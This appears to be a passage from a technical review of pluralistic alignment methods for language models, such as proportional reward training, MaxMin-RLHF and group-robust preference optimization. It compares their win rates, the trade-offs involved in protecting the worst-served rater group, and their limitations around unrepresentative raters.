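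| Test | Win rate, standard training | Win rate, proportional method | Proportionality, standard training | Proportionality, proportional method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 78% | 60% | 0 | 0.49 |
| Colours | 86% | 62% | 0 | 0.09 |
| Expertise | 77% | 76% | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Style | 85% | 84% | 0.38 | 0.50 |

The trade-off is clearest for the films, where proportionality improved but win rate fell by 18 points. Developers can adjust a setting to give up less win rate in exchange for a smaller gain in proportionality. The language-model results are less impressive. In theory, proportionality should be perfect with only two groups, but in the expertise test one group still received only a seventh of its share. Kim and colleagues say that using GPT-4.1 to sort the model's answers by group introduced noise into these figures.

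The main limitation for correcting an unrepresentative pool is that "population" here means the raters, whose votes contain no information about people who did not vote. In the three-age-group example, 63% of the raters prefer A, so the method would give A 63% of the time, although only 49% of the public prefers it.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a related method with the same limitation. It uses a small set of reward models in which the share favouring each response matches the split among raters. A developer could weight the votes by age before applying either method, which would make the split 49% to 51%, but that would again require knowing the raters' ages.

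### Protecting the worst-served group

Some training methods aim to make the model as good as possible for whichever group it serves worst, rather than to represent a population, so they don't require each group's share of the population.

MaxMin-RLHF finds the groups itself. It needs a pseudonymous number that links each rater's choices, and the developer must decide how many groups to look for. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, use the following steps:

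1. Start with one reward model for each group.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on the raters assigned to it, and repeat from step 2 until the assignments settle.
4. Train the language model, at each step, to raise the score of the group that is currently least satisfied.

The MaxMin-RLHF paper tested its method on raters simulated by GPT-4, in two groups with contrasting preferences. With ten majority raters for every minority one, a single reward model predicted 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's. A language model trained on that reward model beat the original model 55% of the time by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. With MaxMin-RLHF, those win rates were 58% and 60%.

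The clustering put every simulated rater in the right group after four rounds, but real raters are harder to sort because their opinions overlap more and each may supply only a few choices. If the developer has no numbers linking a rater's choices, the groups may be impossible to separate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports that pairwise votes alone are sometimes not enough to separate hidden groups, and that some researchers therefore propose richer feedback, such as three-way comparisons.

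*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that, unlike MaxMin-RLHF, requires a label for each rater's group. The method adds this label to the prompt and shifts weight during training towards groups with high losses. Ramesh and colleagues tested it on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, treating each country's most popular answer as the preferred response. Compared with ordinary training, it lowered the loss of the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. They acknowledge that the method may be too cautious and reduce average performance, so they also offer a version that balances average performance against that of the worst-served group.

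The example with three age groups shows how this aim differs from representing a population. The table gives the share of people who receive the response they prefer.

| The model gives | Young | Middle-aged | Older | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 70% | 50% | 30% | 49% |
| Always B | 30% | 50% | 70% | 51% |
| A and B equally often | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A developer who wants to satisfy as many people as possible would always give B. One who wants to protect the worst-served group would give A and B equally often, which would lower average satisfaction by only one point. But this second developer would choose an equal split however small the older group was. If older people were 1% of the population and young people 64%, always giving A would satisfy 63% of everyone, and protecting the older group would still reduce this to 50%.

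The list of groups therefore matters as much as population shares do in ordinary weighting. Any group the developer adds gains strong influence over the result, while those left off have no protection. This may be right for judgments of harm, where Coyne puts diversity ahead of correct proportions, but it is harder to defend for matters of taste.

A high loss also doesn't always mean that the model serves a group badly. If a group is evenly split between two responses, its loss can't fall below 0.69, while the minimum for a group split 70 to 30 is 0.61. Training can end up concentrating on a divided group that it can't help. One remedy is to compare each group's result with the best possible for that group. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes one such method, which infers types of preference from the data and then minimises the largest regret, where regret is how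 far a type's result falls short of the best it could have been.

These methods also don't remove selection bias within a group. *TPO* (2026) points out that worst-group training treats each group's data as fixed. If the older raters are unusually keen on technology, the model will protect the interests of older people like them rather than those of older people in general.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, go further by giving different users different responses. Their method needs one comparison per rater and no population shares, and its guarantee covers every listed group at once, even when groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees. When everyone got the same mix of coffees, the worst-served group would have got 28% more satisfaction from the mix that suited it best. When responses were tailored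 to groups, that figure fell to 8%. However, the system must know which groups each user belongs to, as well as each rater, so it needs personal data from everyone who uses the model instead of only a few thousand paid raters.
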